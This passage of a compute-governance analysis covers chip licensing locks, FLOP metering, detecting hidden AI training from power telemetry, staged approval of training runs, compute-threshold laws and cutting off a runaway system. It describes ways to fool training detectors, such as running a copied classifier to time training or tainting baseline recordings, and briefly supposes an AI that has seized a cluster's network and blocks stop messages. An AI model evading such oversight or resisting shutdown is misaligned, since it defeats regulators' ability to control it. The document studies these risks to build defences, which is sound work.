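| Data moved to the rest of the server | Saving copies of a model, loading data, training across chips | Much ordinary work does the same | Moderate |

Counting operations directly would remove the need to guess utilisation. The count would have to include both floating-point and integer arithmetic, or a developer could move work to whichever kind the meter did not count. The regulator would also need a rule for adding up operations in different formats, since a 16-bit multiplication and an 8-bit one do not require the same amount of computation. Counting clock cycles avoids these complications, and O'Gara and colleagues report Petrie's view that cycle counts are harder to tamper with.

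Measuring energy partly makes up for the weakness of a cycle count, because a waiting chip draws less power than a busy one. Ansari points out that data centres already meter their electricity and that inspectors could convert the readings into an approximate number of FLOP. The largest sites are easy to spot this way. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day during training. The 100,000 chips in the example, at an assumed 700 watts each, would use 1.68 million kWh a day, excluding cooling.

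A chip could also keep several of these counts at once, so anyone who falsified one would have to make the others match. The cheapest way to start would be to adapt the counters that chips already have. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined cheat, because firmware can access those counters, but suitable for domestic rules where data-centre companies cooperate.

### Telling training from other work

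Even with an exact count of operations, a regulator would not know what they were for. A cluster that used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in five months might have trained a model, answered users' questions with an existing one (inference) or modelled the weather. It might also have done reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts it according to the results. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to spend 80% of its computing on inference and 20% on training, when it is using the whole data centre for one training run. If all 5 × 10^26 FLOP went to one training run, the same claim would reduce the declared training to 10^26 FLOP.

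Researchers have tried to check such claims from the physical effects of the computation, such as changes in a chip's power use. In April 2026, Ansari cited 95% accuracy at recognising AI training in clouds whose customers weren't hiding anything. He noted that nobody had systematically tested evasion or published a false-positive rate for detection from power use. Three later studies have begun to address both problems.

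In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded, once a second, nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU and built a classifier, a program that labelled each stretch of readings as training or other work. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs that weren't used to build it, and it labelled other work as training 3.06% of the time.

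They then invented 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier to catch them. On a family it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 92.2% of the time on average. The hardest disguises to detect came from attackers who had a copy of an earlier version of the classifier. One trick was to place four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. Another was to run the copied classifier alongside the job and train only while its estimated probability of training was below 30%. Against new disguises of this kind, the final classifier's detection rate was between 43% and 87%.

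Hiding training by spreading out the extra work it requires, or by mixing that work with other jobs, also slows the training down. Training needs about three times as much computing as inference on the same amount of text. Both pass data forward through the model, but training then works backward to find out how to adjust the model, and this backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one.

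These results depend on genuine readings. The operator's own software collects them, so a dishonest operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs hardware that protects the readings, signs them before sending them to the regulator, and stops anyone from replacing the classifier.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor to the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, so they didn't have to rely on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimiser update, when the program changes the model's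 parameters.

Their four disguises cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had never seen that disguise. The fourth mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone. The classifier caught between 48% and 88% of these runs, depending on the model, and at least 98% once Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looked for the dip. LoRA is better suited to adapting an existing model than to building a new one, so this disguise would be less useful for hiding a large new training run. (Gargiulo and Kulp credit Rahman and Tajdari with 98.2% accuracy on unseen disguises, but that was their overall accuracy. The figure for unseen disguises was 92.2%.)

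*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes the opposite approach. The operator declares what a chip will do, an inspector records the electric current while the chip does it, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current differs from that record. The inspector doesn't have to predict how someone might disguise training. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about 28 minutes of that time. With so little inference in the test, the false alarm rate while a chip is serving users could be as high as about six an hour.

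The original recording is this method's weak point, because inspectors have to make it on a chip the operator controls. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed one of the hidden training runs completely. It still caught undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so an inspector making the obvious checks would have thought it was working. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must control the recording, repeat it in several sessions, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work.

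An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something its operator hadn't declared. Undeclared non-AI work set it off almost continuously. A company that serves many models to many users would have to declare and record many workloads, but Kimpson tested only one model.

All of these error rates apply to one chip or one small group of chips. If 100,000 chips were only serving users and the classifier checked each of them once, a false-positive rate of 3.06% would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. A regulator would have to combine evidence from many chips over a longer time, which should help because a large run involves thousands of chips working in step. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of training that they had tried to disguise across several chips, but their largest machine had only eight chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham,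 2026) considers the power supply of a whole data centre, where a detector could find training hidden in declared inference. The paper uses simulated power data, so the method still needs a test at a real site.

Reinforcement learning is a larger gap, because none of the three experiments on real chips lists it among the types of training tested. A reinforcement learning run spends much of its time generating text, as inference does, and updates the model in between. The most successful disguises also mixed inference with occasional updates, so the published accuracy figures may not apply to reinforcement learning.

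Declarations of training runs would give the regulator specific claims to check. An essay in the magazine Asterisk proposed that anyone with a large number of chips should register training runs in advance. If the developer and the data centre both registered a run, the regulator could compare their accounts. Petrie and Aarne describe checking a declaration afterwards by taking snapshots of the chips' memory at random moments and storing a hash of each in secure hardware. The developer later hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that took the model from one to the next. An invented snapshot won't match the stored hash. Regulators could also run improved classifiers on old records, so an operator who escapes detection at first might still be caught later.

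### Which chips belong to one run

A hundred thousand chips could be doing one large training run or a hundred smaller ones, and the regulator can find only hints of which in the licence records. If thousands of chips start on the same day and renew together, they may be working on one run. But an owner could stagger the renewals, and chips doing unrelated work might renew together because someone switched on the whole building at once.

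Cloud companies have better evidence. According to Ansari, their ordinary business records include the type and number of accelerators, how long a customer used them, how the network connected them and how much data it carried. But each company has records only of its own customers, so a developer that split a run among three clouds would look like a smaller customer to each.

Inside a private cluster, the operator's management software usually has a full map of the network, but the operator could falsify it. O'Gara and colleagues note that individual parts hold too little information to replace that map. A network switch's data, for instance, covers only the devices directly connected to it. They suggest encrypting the traffic between chips and limiting which chips receive the decryption keys, so that the regulator would know which chips could have worked together. A cheat might still tamper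 with a few devices and use them to pass results between two supposedly separate clusters, which would take much less effort than tampering with every chip.

A commenter on *Crypto-fed Computation* suggested that chips could report unusual concentrations of computing, such as a large amount of heavily used hardware on a very fast network. This might expose unregistered projects without revealing anything about ordinary users. Aguirre replied that he was mostly thinking of large, known clusters, where it would be easy to tell AI work from gaming or cryptocurrency mining.

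Petrie and Aarne sketch a more complete solution in which the FLOP count travels with the data. It relies on the guarantee processor beside each accelerator:

1. At the start, the guarantee processor restarts its accelerator to clear any old data, creates a new ID for the session and sets the accelerator's FLOP count to zero.
2. It keeps a log of IDs and their FLOP counts, and attaches the whole log to any data that the accelerator sends to another.
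3. The receiving processor adds any new IDs to its own log. If it already has an ID, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
4. The sum of the counts in its log shows how much computing could have contributed to the data it now holds.

The separate IDs prevent double counting. Suppose that chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its own result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, including A's 2,000 operations. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries for A and B give the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million accelerators would take up about 30 MB, which Petrie and Aarne consider small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

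A developer might try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model, removing it from the cluster and bringing it back as outside data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to confirm where large amounts of incoming data came from, or else make the developer wait before using them. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27. The nine waits between them would add 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.)

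This method also misses some work, because the count travels only with data that one accelerator sends to another. Computation that produces nothing worth sending may not be counted. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a failed attempt to produce a chain of reasoning for a model to learn from. Reinforcement learning can involve many such discarded attempts, so the total might be too low for this kind of training, on which classifiers also haven't yet been tested.

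### What the record gives away

A licence record could be valuable to a competitor even though it contains no model parameters or training data. Anyone who read the 2.2 million entries from the illustrative run would learn when the developer started, how many chips it used, and roughly how large its next model might be. O'Gara and colleagues worry that such leaks, or even the fear of them, could push developers to move faster and take less care over safety. Governments would be even more reluctant to reveal how much computing their armed forces use.

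They also recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s. It would have encrypted phone calls but let government agencies listen once they had established their authority. Objections over privacy and weak security kept it from wide use. An AI chip that reports only how many cycles it has used is much less intrusive, but its supporters would have to persuade people that it couldn't report anything else.

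Detailed physical measurements carry a greater risk, because a sensor that helps an inspector recognise training might also help a spy steal the model. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, other researchers have recovered the structure and parameters of neural networks from physical side channels, the signals that hardware gives off as it works. One precaution is to sample less often. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million samples a second, but their classifier worked nearly as well with one sample in 256, or about 39,000 a second. Rahman and Tajdari needed only one set of readings a second. Neither study measured how much secret information remains at these lower rates.

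The chips could also process the readings and send out only a conclusion. For example, a protected program could add up the work of a whole cluster and sign a statement that the run used less than 10^26 FLOP. The regulator would get the fact it needs without receiving a daily history of every chip. O'Gara and colleagues say that research is still needed on how the protected areas of thousands of chips could produce a joint report, and that existing protected areas have security flaws.

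Petrie and Aarne suggest that a developer could answer a false alarm without revealing its real work by running a small, harmless job that triggers the same alarm. They also propose keeping detailed logs on site, like an aircraft's black box, and opening them only after an incident. Alternatively, regulators could receive the logs after a delay, when the information would be less useful to competitors.

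A licensing system can't hide everything from the key-holder, who has to know which chips it is licensing. Longer licences would reveal less about timing, since a monthly renewal gives only a rough idea of when a run started. But they would let a chip keep running for longer after the key-holder decided to stop it.

### Separating the monitor from the key-holder

If the key-holder also keeps the only record of whom it supplied, outsiders have to trust that record. Aguirre's *Crypto-fed Computation* avoids this problem with a token scheme, in which the chips' payments appear on a public ledger that a separate monitor can watch. In his signed-message and one-time-key schemes, requests go to the key-holder, so the monitor would need the key-holder's help to see them.

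At 10^18 operations per token, the illustrative run would use about 3.5 million tokens a day and 500 million in all. Anyone who knew which wallets belonged to the developer could add up the total. The controller could still favour a developer by giving it extra tokens, but not in secret. The monitor could expose this but couldn't stop anyone's chips. This division of powers might suit an international agreement in which one body issues the tokens and each member government wants to check that the others get no more than their share.

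The ledger wouldn't show that a chip had stopped charging properly for its work, so inspectors would still need to check the hardware. They would also need a reliable list of who owned each wallet, or a developer could divide its spending among wallets that appeared to belong to other companies. Because the ledger is public, competitors could also read it. Limiting access to approved monitors would reduce that problem, but someone would then have to decide who qualified and make sure the controller couldn't shut those monitors out.

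## Approving a large training run

Somebody has to decide which training runs should get licences, because a chip licence contains no information about the model being trained. Several people have proposed ways to approve AI projects, and Petrie's licence format is specific enough to work out how an approval could be sent to the chips.

### Who applies, and what they declare

A regulator can approve the company that owns the chips, each training run, or both. Approving the company is less work, and it works well for checking facts that rarely change, such as who controls the company and how well it guards its buildings. But a company with a clean record can still start a dangerous project. Approving each run addresses this risk, though it requires more paperwork and a definition of where one run ends and the next begins.

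Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. Under the bill, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

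Size usually determines who has to apply. The regulator can set a threshold for either the total computation in a run or the capacity of a cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives 10^20 operations a second as a typical figure for capacity. The illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, has exactly that capacity. A regulator can measure capacity before training starts, but a capacity rule would also cover a cluster used only to answer users' questions. The regulator could sensibly use capacity to decide who must register and the planned total computation to decide which projects need approval.

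Owners with few chips could get their licences automatically. Three thousand chips running at full speed for a year would do about 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so their owner couldn't reach 10^26 FLOP in a year even by using every chip for a single run. If the chips ran twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, the limit would be about 1,500 chips. Several small owners could still pool their chips or rent them all to one developer, so an automatic licence would have to require the owner to identify large customers.

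A 2023 essay in Asterisk lists what a developer might declare when registering a run: what it is training and how, its safety measures, the previous generation's test results, and the tests planned for the new model. For chip licensing, the regulator would also need the chips' IDs, the planned FLOP, the number format, the start date, and the expected utilisation.

Some of this is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose another developer asks for the same number of chips as the illustrative run used, for the same 145 days, but declares only 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That implies 16% utilisation instead of 40%. The explanation might be innocent, such as a slow network, or the developer might plan to use the remaining capacity for something it hasn't declared.

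Safeguards are much harder to judge. The Asterisk essay, whose author worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, pointed out that nobody knew how to train a model that would consistently refuse to do harm. The regulator therefore can't ask for proof of safety. It can ask what the previous model could do and limit how much larger the next one may be, one of the standards the essay suggests. It can also require good cybersecurity to prevent theft of the finished model.

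### From an approval to chip licences

Once the regulator approves a run, the key-holder has to translate the approval into something a chip can count. With Petrie's firmware licence, the unit is clock cycles. The steps might be:

1. The regulator sends the key-holder the list of approved chips, the amount of computation and an expiry date.
2. The key-holder converts FLOP into cycles, using an agreed utilisation.
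3. It signs licences for each chip on the list, and the developer loads them.
4. The chips return signed meter readings, and the regulator compares them with the plan.
5. The key-holder signs more licences only if the regulator confirms the next part of the run.

The amount of computation a licence allows depends on the developer's utilisation, which the key-holder has to estimate. To supply 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, the key-holder would give each chip about 4.25 × 10^15 cycles, or 4.25 of Petrie's example licences. If the developer then achieved 50%, it would get 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP from the same licences. A regulator that needed a firm limit would have to assume that the chips never wait for data. It would then issue 1.7 × 10^15 cycles at a time, enough for 11.6 days, and a developer running at 40% would need more licences to finish. Meters that count operations directly would remove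 the need to estimate utilisation.

Hardware failures can change the list of chips during a run. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it was training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and attributed roughly three quarters of them to hardware. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day. Not every interruption requires a new chip, but a developer can't wait for a committee to approve each replacement. The key-holder could approve a few thousand named spares in advance and license a spare only when the developer reports which chip it replaces. The total allowance for the run would stay the same.

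Between training runs, a company with 100,000 chips may use them to serve customers, so a regulator that cut off all licences during those periods would shut down that service too. The regulator would probably issue automatic licences for ordinary work, even to very large owners. But Petrie's licence doesn't specify whether a chip is to be used for serving users or training a model. An owner could apply for a modest run, then secretly continue it with cycles licensed for serving customers.

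The two main ways to limit this are to inspect the work, using the classifiers and declarations that researchers have begun to test, and to restrict how chips connect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes "fixed set" mechanisms, which confine chips to predetermined clusters. A small cluster could still answer users' questions, since one copy of a model needs only a limited number of chips, but it would be hard to combine many such clusters for a very large training run. The owner would lose flexibility, and the restriction would need hardware beyond a simple licence lock.

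### Licensing the run in five parts

The regulator could license the illustrative run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in five parts of 10^26 FLOP, each lasting about 29 days. Before each renewal, evaluators would test the latest saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. If they found something alarming, the key-holder would withhold the next licences, and the run would end by the time the chips used up their existing allowance.

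This gives the regulator four decisions during the run in addition to the one at the start. At the first of these, 80% of the computation still lies ahead. The developer also has a strong reason to cooperate with the evaluators, because it needs their result to continue. (A system that becomes dangerous in the middle of a part calls for an emergency stop, which is a different problem.)

Waiting is expensive. Assume that each chip rents for $2 an hour:

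| | Time | Rent for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run without pauses | 145 days | $694 million |
| One idle week | 7 days | $33.6 million |
| An idle week before each of four renewals | 28 days | $134 million |

Four idle weeks would add about 19% to the rent and extend the run to 173 days. Every extra dollar on the hourly price adds $16.8 million to the cost of an idle week. These figures exclude salaries and any loss from releasing the model a month after a competitor. But a pause doesn't destroy any work, because the developer saves a checkpoint and restarts from it. In the meantime, the developer could use some of the chips for permitted work.

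Much of the waiting could be avoided by testing a checkpoint from day 22 while the chips finish the remaining week of the first part. However, evaluators would be judging a model trained with 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would add another 2.4 × 10^25 before the decision, which is more than twice the EU AI Act's threshold. If a test overran, the key-holder could extend the allowance by a few days, although it would then be under pressure to keep extending it.

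Equal parts may not be the best division either. A model's performance tends to improve with each multiplication of computation, and an extra 10^26 FLOP doubles the total at the first renewal but adds only 25% at the last. The regulator could instead allow at most 50% more computation after each evaluation. This resembles the Asterisk essay's rule about size increases, applied within a single run. The checkpoints would come at 1, 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the run could then finish at 5 × 10^26. This schedule also has five parts, but the second would last only 14 days and the fifth about 47. The regulator would have much less control over timing near the end, so it might reasonably prefer a compromise between the two schedules.

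The evaluations are a weak point, because a reassuring test partway through a run could understate what the model can already do with a little more work. A checkpoint from the middle of a run often performs worse than a finished model trained with the same amount of computation, because developers improve the finished model by making smaller and smaller adjustments to its parameters towards the end. The checkpoint also hasn't had the later training that makes a model good at following instructions and solving problems. Evaluators could ask the developer to finish a copy of each checkpoint with brief further training, and test that copy instead. Even then, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out, a test for known dangers doesn't address unknown ones.

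### Refusal, delay and changes of plan

A regulator that refuses an application can withhold licences for that run alone or withhold all licences from the chips involved. Refusing only the run is proportionate, but it works only if the regulator can tell when the owner is using ordinary licences to train the forbidden model. Withholding all licences is far more secure, but it would idle a $33.6 million-a-week cluster and cut off every unrelated customer using it. A reasonable policy would start with the narrower refusal and extend it to all the owner's chips only after evidence of cheating.

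A regulator that refuses a training run needs to give written reasons and allow an appeal, since it could use the power to refuse runs to favour one company over another. How much a developer has to prove depends on the purpose of the regime. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts the burden on the developer by treating AI development as an attempt to create superintelligence if it breaks the treaty's limits and lacks explicit authorisation from an international body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. In a regime like this, the licensing office would normally refuse applications for frontier runs and would spend most of its time on permitted work.

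Delay has the same effect as refusal, because chips stop if nobody signs. A legislature could give the regulator a deadline, say 60 days, and choose what happens if it passes. If runs are then approved by default, the key-holder must sign automatically, and an understaffed office will let through runs that nobody has examined. Under a default of refusal, the same staff shortage stops the industry. Stan reports that the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would begin at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, so the speed of government hiring would help determine when anyone could train an advanced model.

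For a run already under way, short extensions while a decision is pending seem fairer than an abrupt stop, provided the law caps their number. The regulator also has to act quickly when a run should be stopped. The Asterisk essay calls for enforcement within weeks or months, and cites the decade-long Bell antitrust case as an example of how slow governments can be. Licensing a run in parts helps, because the next deadline is never more than 29 days away.

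A developer might change its plans during training, either to continue because the model is still improving at 5 × 10^26 FLOP or to switch to new data. The approval could allow small changes, such as 5% more computation, and require a new application for a larger total, more chips or a different purpose. Adding chips should require a separate check even if the total stays the same, because it gives evaluators less time to prepare for each decision. With 200,000 chips, each part of 10^26 FLOP would last about 14 days, which would give them half the time.

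### How current laws compare

Three laws already impose duties on developers based on how much computation they use in training. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that it will, but it doesn't need permission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26. The Sanders and Casar bill would go further by allowing development only with authorisation. Its threshold, according to Stan, is 10^25 operations.

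| Law or bill | Threshold | When the illustrative run reaches it | Main duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Day 3 | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | These duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California | More than 10^26 | Day 29 | Publish information about new models and report critical incidents; the largest companies also publish safety frameworks | In force since January 2026 |
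| New York | More than 10^26 | Day 29 | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 or more | Day 3 | Obtain a charter, submit plans and get approval before release | In committee |

The illustrative run reaches California's figure of 10^26 just as its first part ends. A regulator that adopted this threshold and treated the first part as unregulated would have no authority over the run until day 29. The regulator therefore has to act on the developer's plan rather than on the amount of computation done so far.

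None of the three laws uses a hardware lock. They rely on developers to count their own computation and on officials to investigate and impose fines. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, describes a ban on superintelligence, a pause and a new regulator, but doesn't mention a lock either. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes more conventional penalties, including loss of authorisation, forfeiture of assets and up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system or make it inoperative, but people would have to carry out the order. Chip licences could enforce the loss of authorisation automatically.

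The bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). US federal policy is still voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system of government scrutiny of models before release, and in September six companies signed a voluntary accord on audits and internal controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A company that joins neither doesn't need anyone's approval to train a model.

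### Whether size tracks danger

A compute threshold makes sense only if the largest runs are the most likely to produce dangerous models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* defends computation as a practical proxy for risk that regulators can measure objectively and act on before the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a more limited case, treating a threshold as a first filter that selects models for closer examination. Small but dangerous models are a serious objection to the first view and a weaker one to the second, as long as the filter still catches most of the models that need attention.

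Better algorithms weaken the filter over time. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models, on several mathematics and coding tests. R1 was built on a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the base model needed roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

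*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At eight months, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years and about 5.5 × 10^23 in five. In five years, a developer could train it in a month on about 530 chips. The approval threshold would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering that model, and the number of applicants would grow every year.

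The usual reply is to keep revising the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests giving new models a broad set of capability tests. If a model matches the previous best with half the computation, the regulator has a reason to halve the threshold. The choice of tests is still open, and the paper recommends a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The law also has to allow quick changes. The European Commission can update its threshold without a vote of the full Parliament. S. 2938, another US bill, starts at 10^26 operations, and a new definition would need a rule from the Secretary of Energy and the approval of Congress, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. Chip licensing doesn't make revisions harder, because the threshold is in the regulator's rules and not in the chip.

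Some evidence also suggests that small developers benefit less from better algorithms than the eight-month figure implies. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the improvements separately and found that most of the measured gain came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. If so, large clusters keep more of their advantage, and the threshold would still have to fall but could fall more slowly.

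Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, is more troublesome because the weaker model can gain abilities without repeating the computation that first produced them. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. One of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored only 47%. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on just 1,000 examples in 26 minutes on 16 H100s. This took about 10^19 FLOP and would cost $14 in rent at $2 per chip-hour.

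Defenders can answer that somebody had to train the strong model first, so the regulator had a chance to examine it. An approval could then include conditions on who may use the model and whether the developer may publish its parameters. This argument is good for the first model to reach a dangerous level, but poor afterwards, when thousands of people may have access to that model's answers. Lawmakers have also tried to cover the copies directly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. A $14 training run, and many larger ones, would be far below that threshold.

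Developers have also moved a good deal of computation to later stages of training. In July 2025 xAI said it had done reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model at the scale of pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. A rule that counted only pre-training would miss this computation. The EU and Californian laws include later training in the total, and a meter on the chip counts computation at any stage.

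Computation spent on answering a question is harder to include. An early version of R1 scored 71% on the same mathematics competition with one attempt per problem. When DeepSeek had it make 64 attempts and took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%. The model had no further training, so its legal FLOP total didn't change. Defenders point out that doing this on a large scale also takes many chips, which a licensing regime could ration. But a group that wanted the answers to a few dangerous questions would need very few chips, which would probably qualify for automatic licences. Whoever approves a training run therefore has to consider what the model can do with plenty of computation per question, and evaluators should test it under those conditions.

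### Training across many sites

Developers can also divide a run among several sites. Chips ordinarily exchange results after every training step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, which greatly reduces the data sent between them. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked new data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work on the same training jobs.

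If all the chips have locks, a developer can't avoid licensing by spreading a run across distant sites, because a chip in Atlanta needs a licence as much as one in Wisconsin. But the regulator would still have to recognise which applications belong to the same run. Five clusters of 20,000 chips could each apply for 10^26 FLOP and together train one model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A rule that adds up all computation contributing to the same model would cover this case, but without a method such as Petrie and Aarne's FLOP count that travels with the data, the regulator would depend on declarations and inspections to enforce it.

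The scheme does not cover chips without locks. The Asterisk essay estimates that about 10,000 laptops, costing $24 million, could do the computation for GPT-3 in a month, or that 600,000 volunteers' laptops could do it overnight. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, the illustrative run would need about 3.2 million laptops for five months, costing more than $7 billion, not counting any losses from slow home connections. Gaming cards and old data-centre chips would be more practical than laptops, but a developer would still need enormous numbers of them.

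Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 but still used roughly a thousandth of the computation of frontier runs. For now, that gap makes it hard to evade a threshold of 10^26 operations by training over the internet. A threshold of 10^24 would be much easier to evade this way, and better algorithms will push regulators towards lower thresholds. The Asterisk essay predicted that ordinary intelligence work would uncover a large decentralised run, since it would involve either many participants or heavy spending on old chips and networking equipment. That seems plausible for a run with millions of laptops, but less so for one that needs only a few thousand unlocked accelerators in several ordinary data centres.

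## Cutting off a runaway system

A regulator that licenses a training run in parts can end it by refusing the next renewal, but a runaway system may have to be stopped sooner. Its operator may have lost control of the machines, may not know what the system is doing, or may refuse to turn it off.

Chips that need permission to continue can be shut off more reliably than chips that run until they receive a message to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that the owner controls what information reaches a chip, and so could block a stop message. An AI system that had taken over a cluster's network could block it too. If the chips needed permission to continue, blocking messages would only make them stop sooner.

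### From noticing to the lapse

Four things have to happen, in this order:

1. Somebody notices that the system is dangerous.
2. Somebody with authority over the key-holder decides to cut it off.
3. The key-holder stops renewing the licences of the chips it runs on.
4. The chips use up their remaining allowance and lapse.

The lock makes the last two steps possible without help from the owner or the AI system, but it doesn't speed up the first two, which may well take longer.

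*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that approvals could be automatic under normal conditions and refused in high-risk ones. But a server that signs every routine renewal request will keep a dangerous system running until somebody tells the server to stop. The deadman's switch would then stop a run if its owner won't cooperate or its cluster has cut its connections, but not if the key-holder hasn't noticed anything wrong. A stricter regime could require a person to confirm each day that a large run's safety reports are in order, so that the run would stop if nobody acted, though somebody who has to approve the same run 145 times may stop reading the reports.

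### How much work is left after the decision

In the fourth step, the chips can keep working until they use up their remaining allowance and any licences the owner has stored. The illustrative run lasts 145 days. If its chips renew daily and the owner has no stored licences, they can do at most one more day's work after the decision, or about 0.7% of the run. With weekly renewal, they can do at most about 4.8%. The average would be half as much in each case, since the decision could come at any point between renewals.

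The shorter the interval between licences, the more licences the key-holder has to issue. Petrie assumes a million chips, each with 1,000 embedded blocks, and two licences a day for every block. The key-holder would then have to issue about 23,000 licences a second. The table shows the rate at other intervals for the same number of chips and blocks.

| Renewal interval | Most the cluster can do after the decision | Share of the run | Licences per second for a million chips |
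|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.03% | 278,000 |
| 12 hours | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.35% | 23,000 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.7% | 11,600 |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.8% | 1,650 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 21% | 390 |

The firmware design needs only one licence per chip, so the figures in the last column would be a thousand times smaller. Even hourly renewal would take 278 signatures a second. The key-holder's signing load is a reason to avoid very short intervals with embedded blocks, but it hardly matters with a firmware lock.

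Honest users have a stronger reason to want long licences, since a communications outage can stop their chips too. But a long licence doesn't protect them by itself, because a chip on a weekly licence that loses contact an hour before renewal can run for only another hour.

A chip must always hold at least three days of allowance to be sure of surviving a three-day outage. If it renews daily, it holds between three and four days' worth at any moment. The key-holder might therefore have to wait four days after renewals stop for the allowance to run out, and the cluster could do 2.8% of the run in that time. The longest wait equals the longest outage that users can always survive plus the renewal interval. With a three-day reserve, switching from daily to hourly renewal shortens that wait only from four days to just over three.

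Hidden reserves of licences are a worse problem. Aguirre pointed out in *Crypto-fed Computation* that a chip could request more keys than it needed and save up "credits" for later, though he thought this would be quite easy to prevent. An owner who had stored ten weekly licences could complete nearly half of the illustrative run after the key-holder stopped signing. For the switch to work in an emergency, it is essential to require proof that a chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones, as Petrie proposed.

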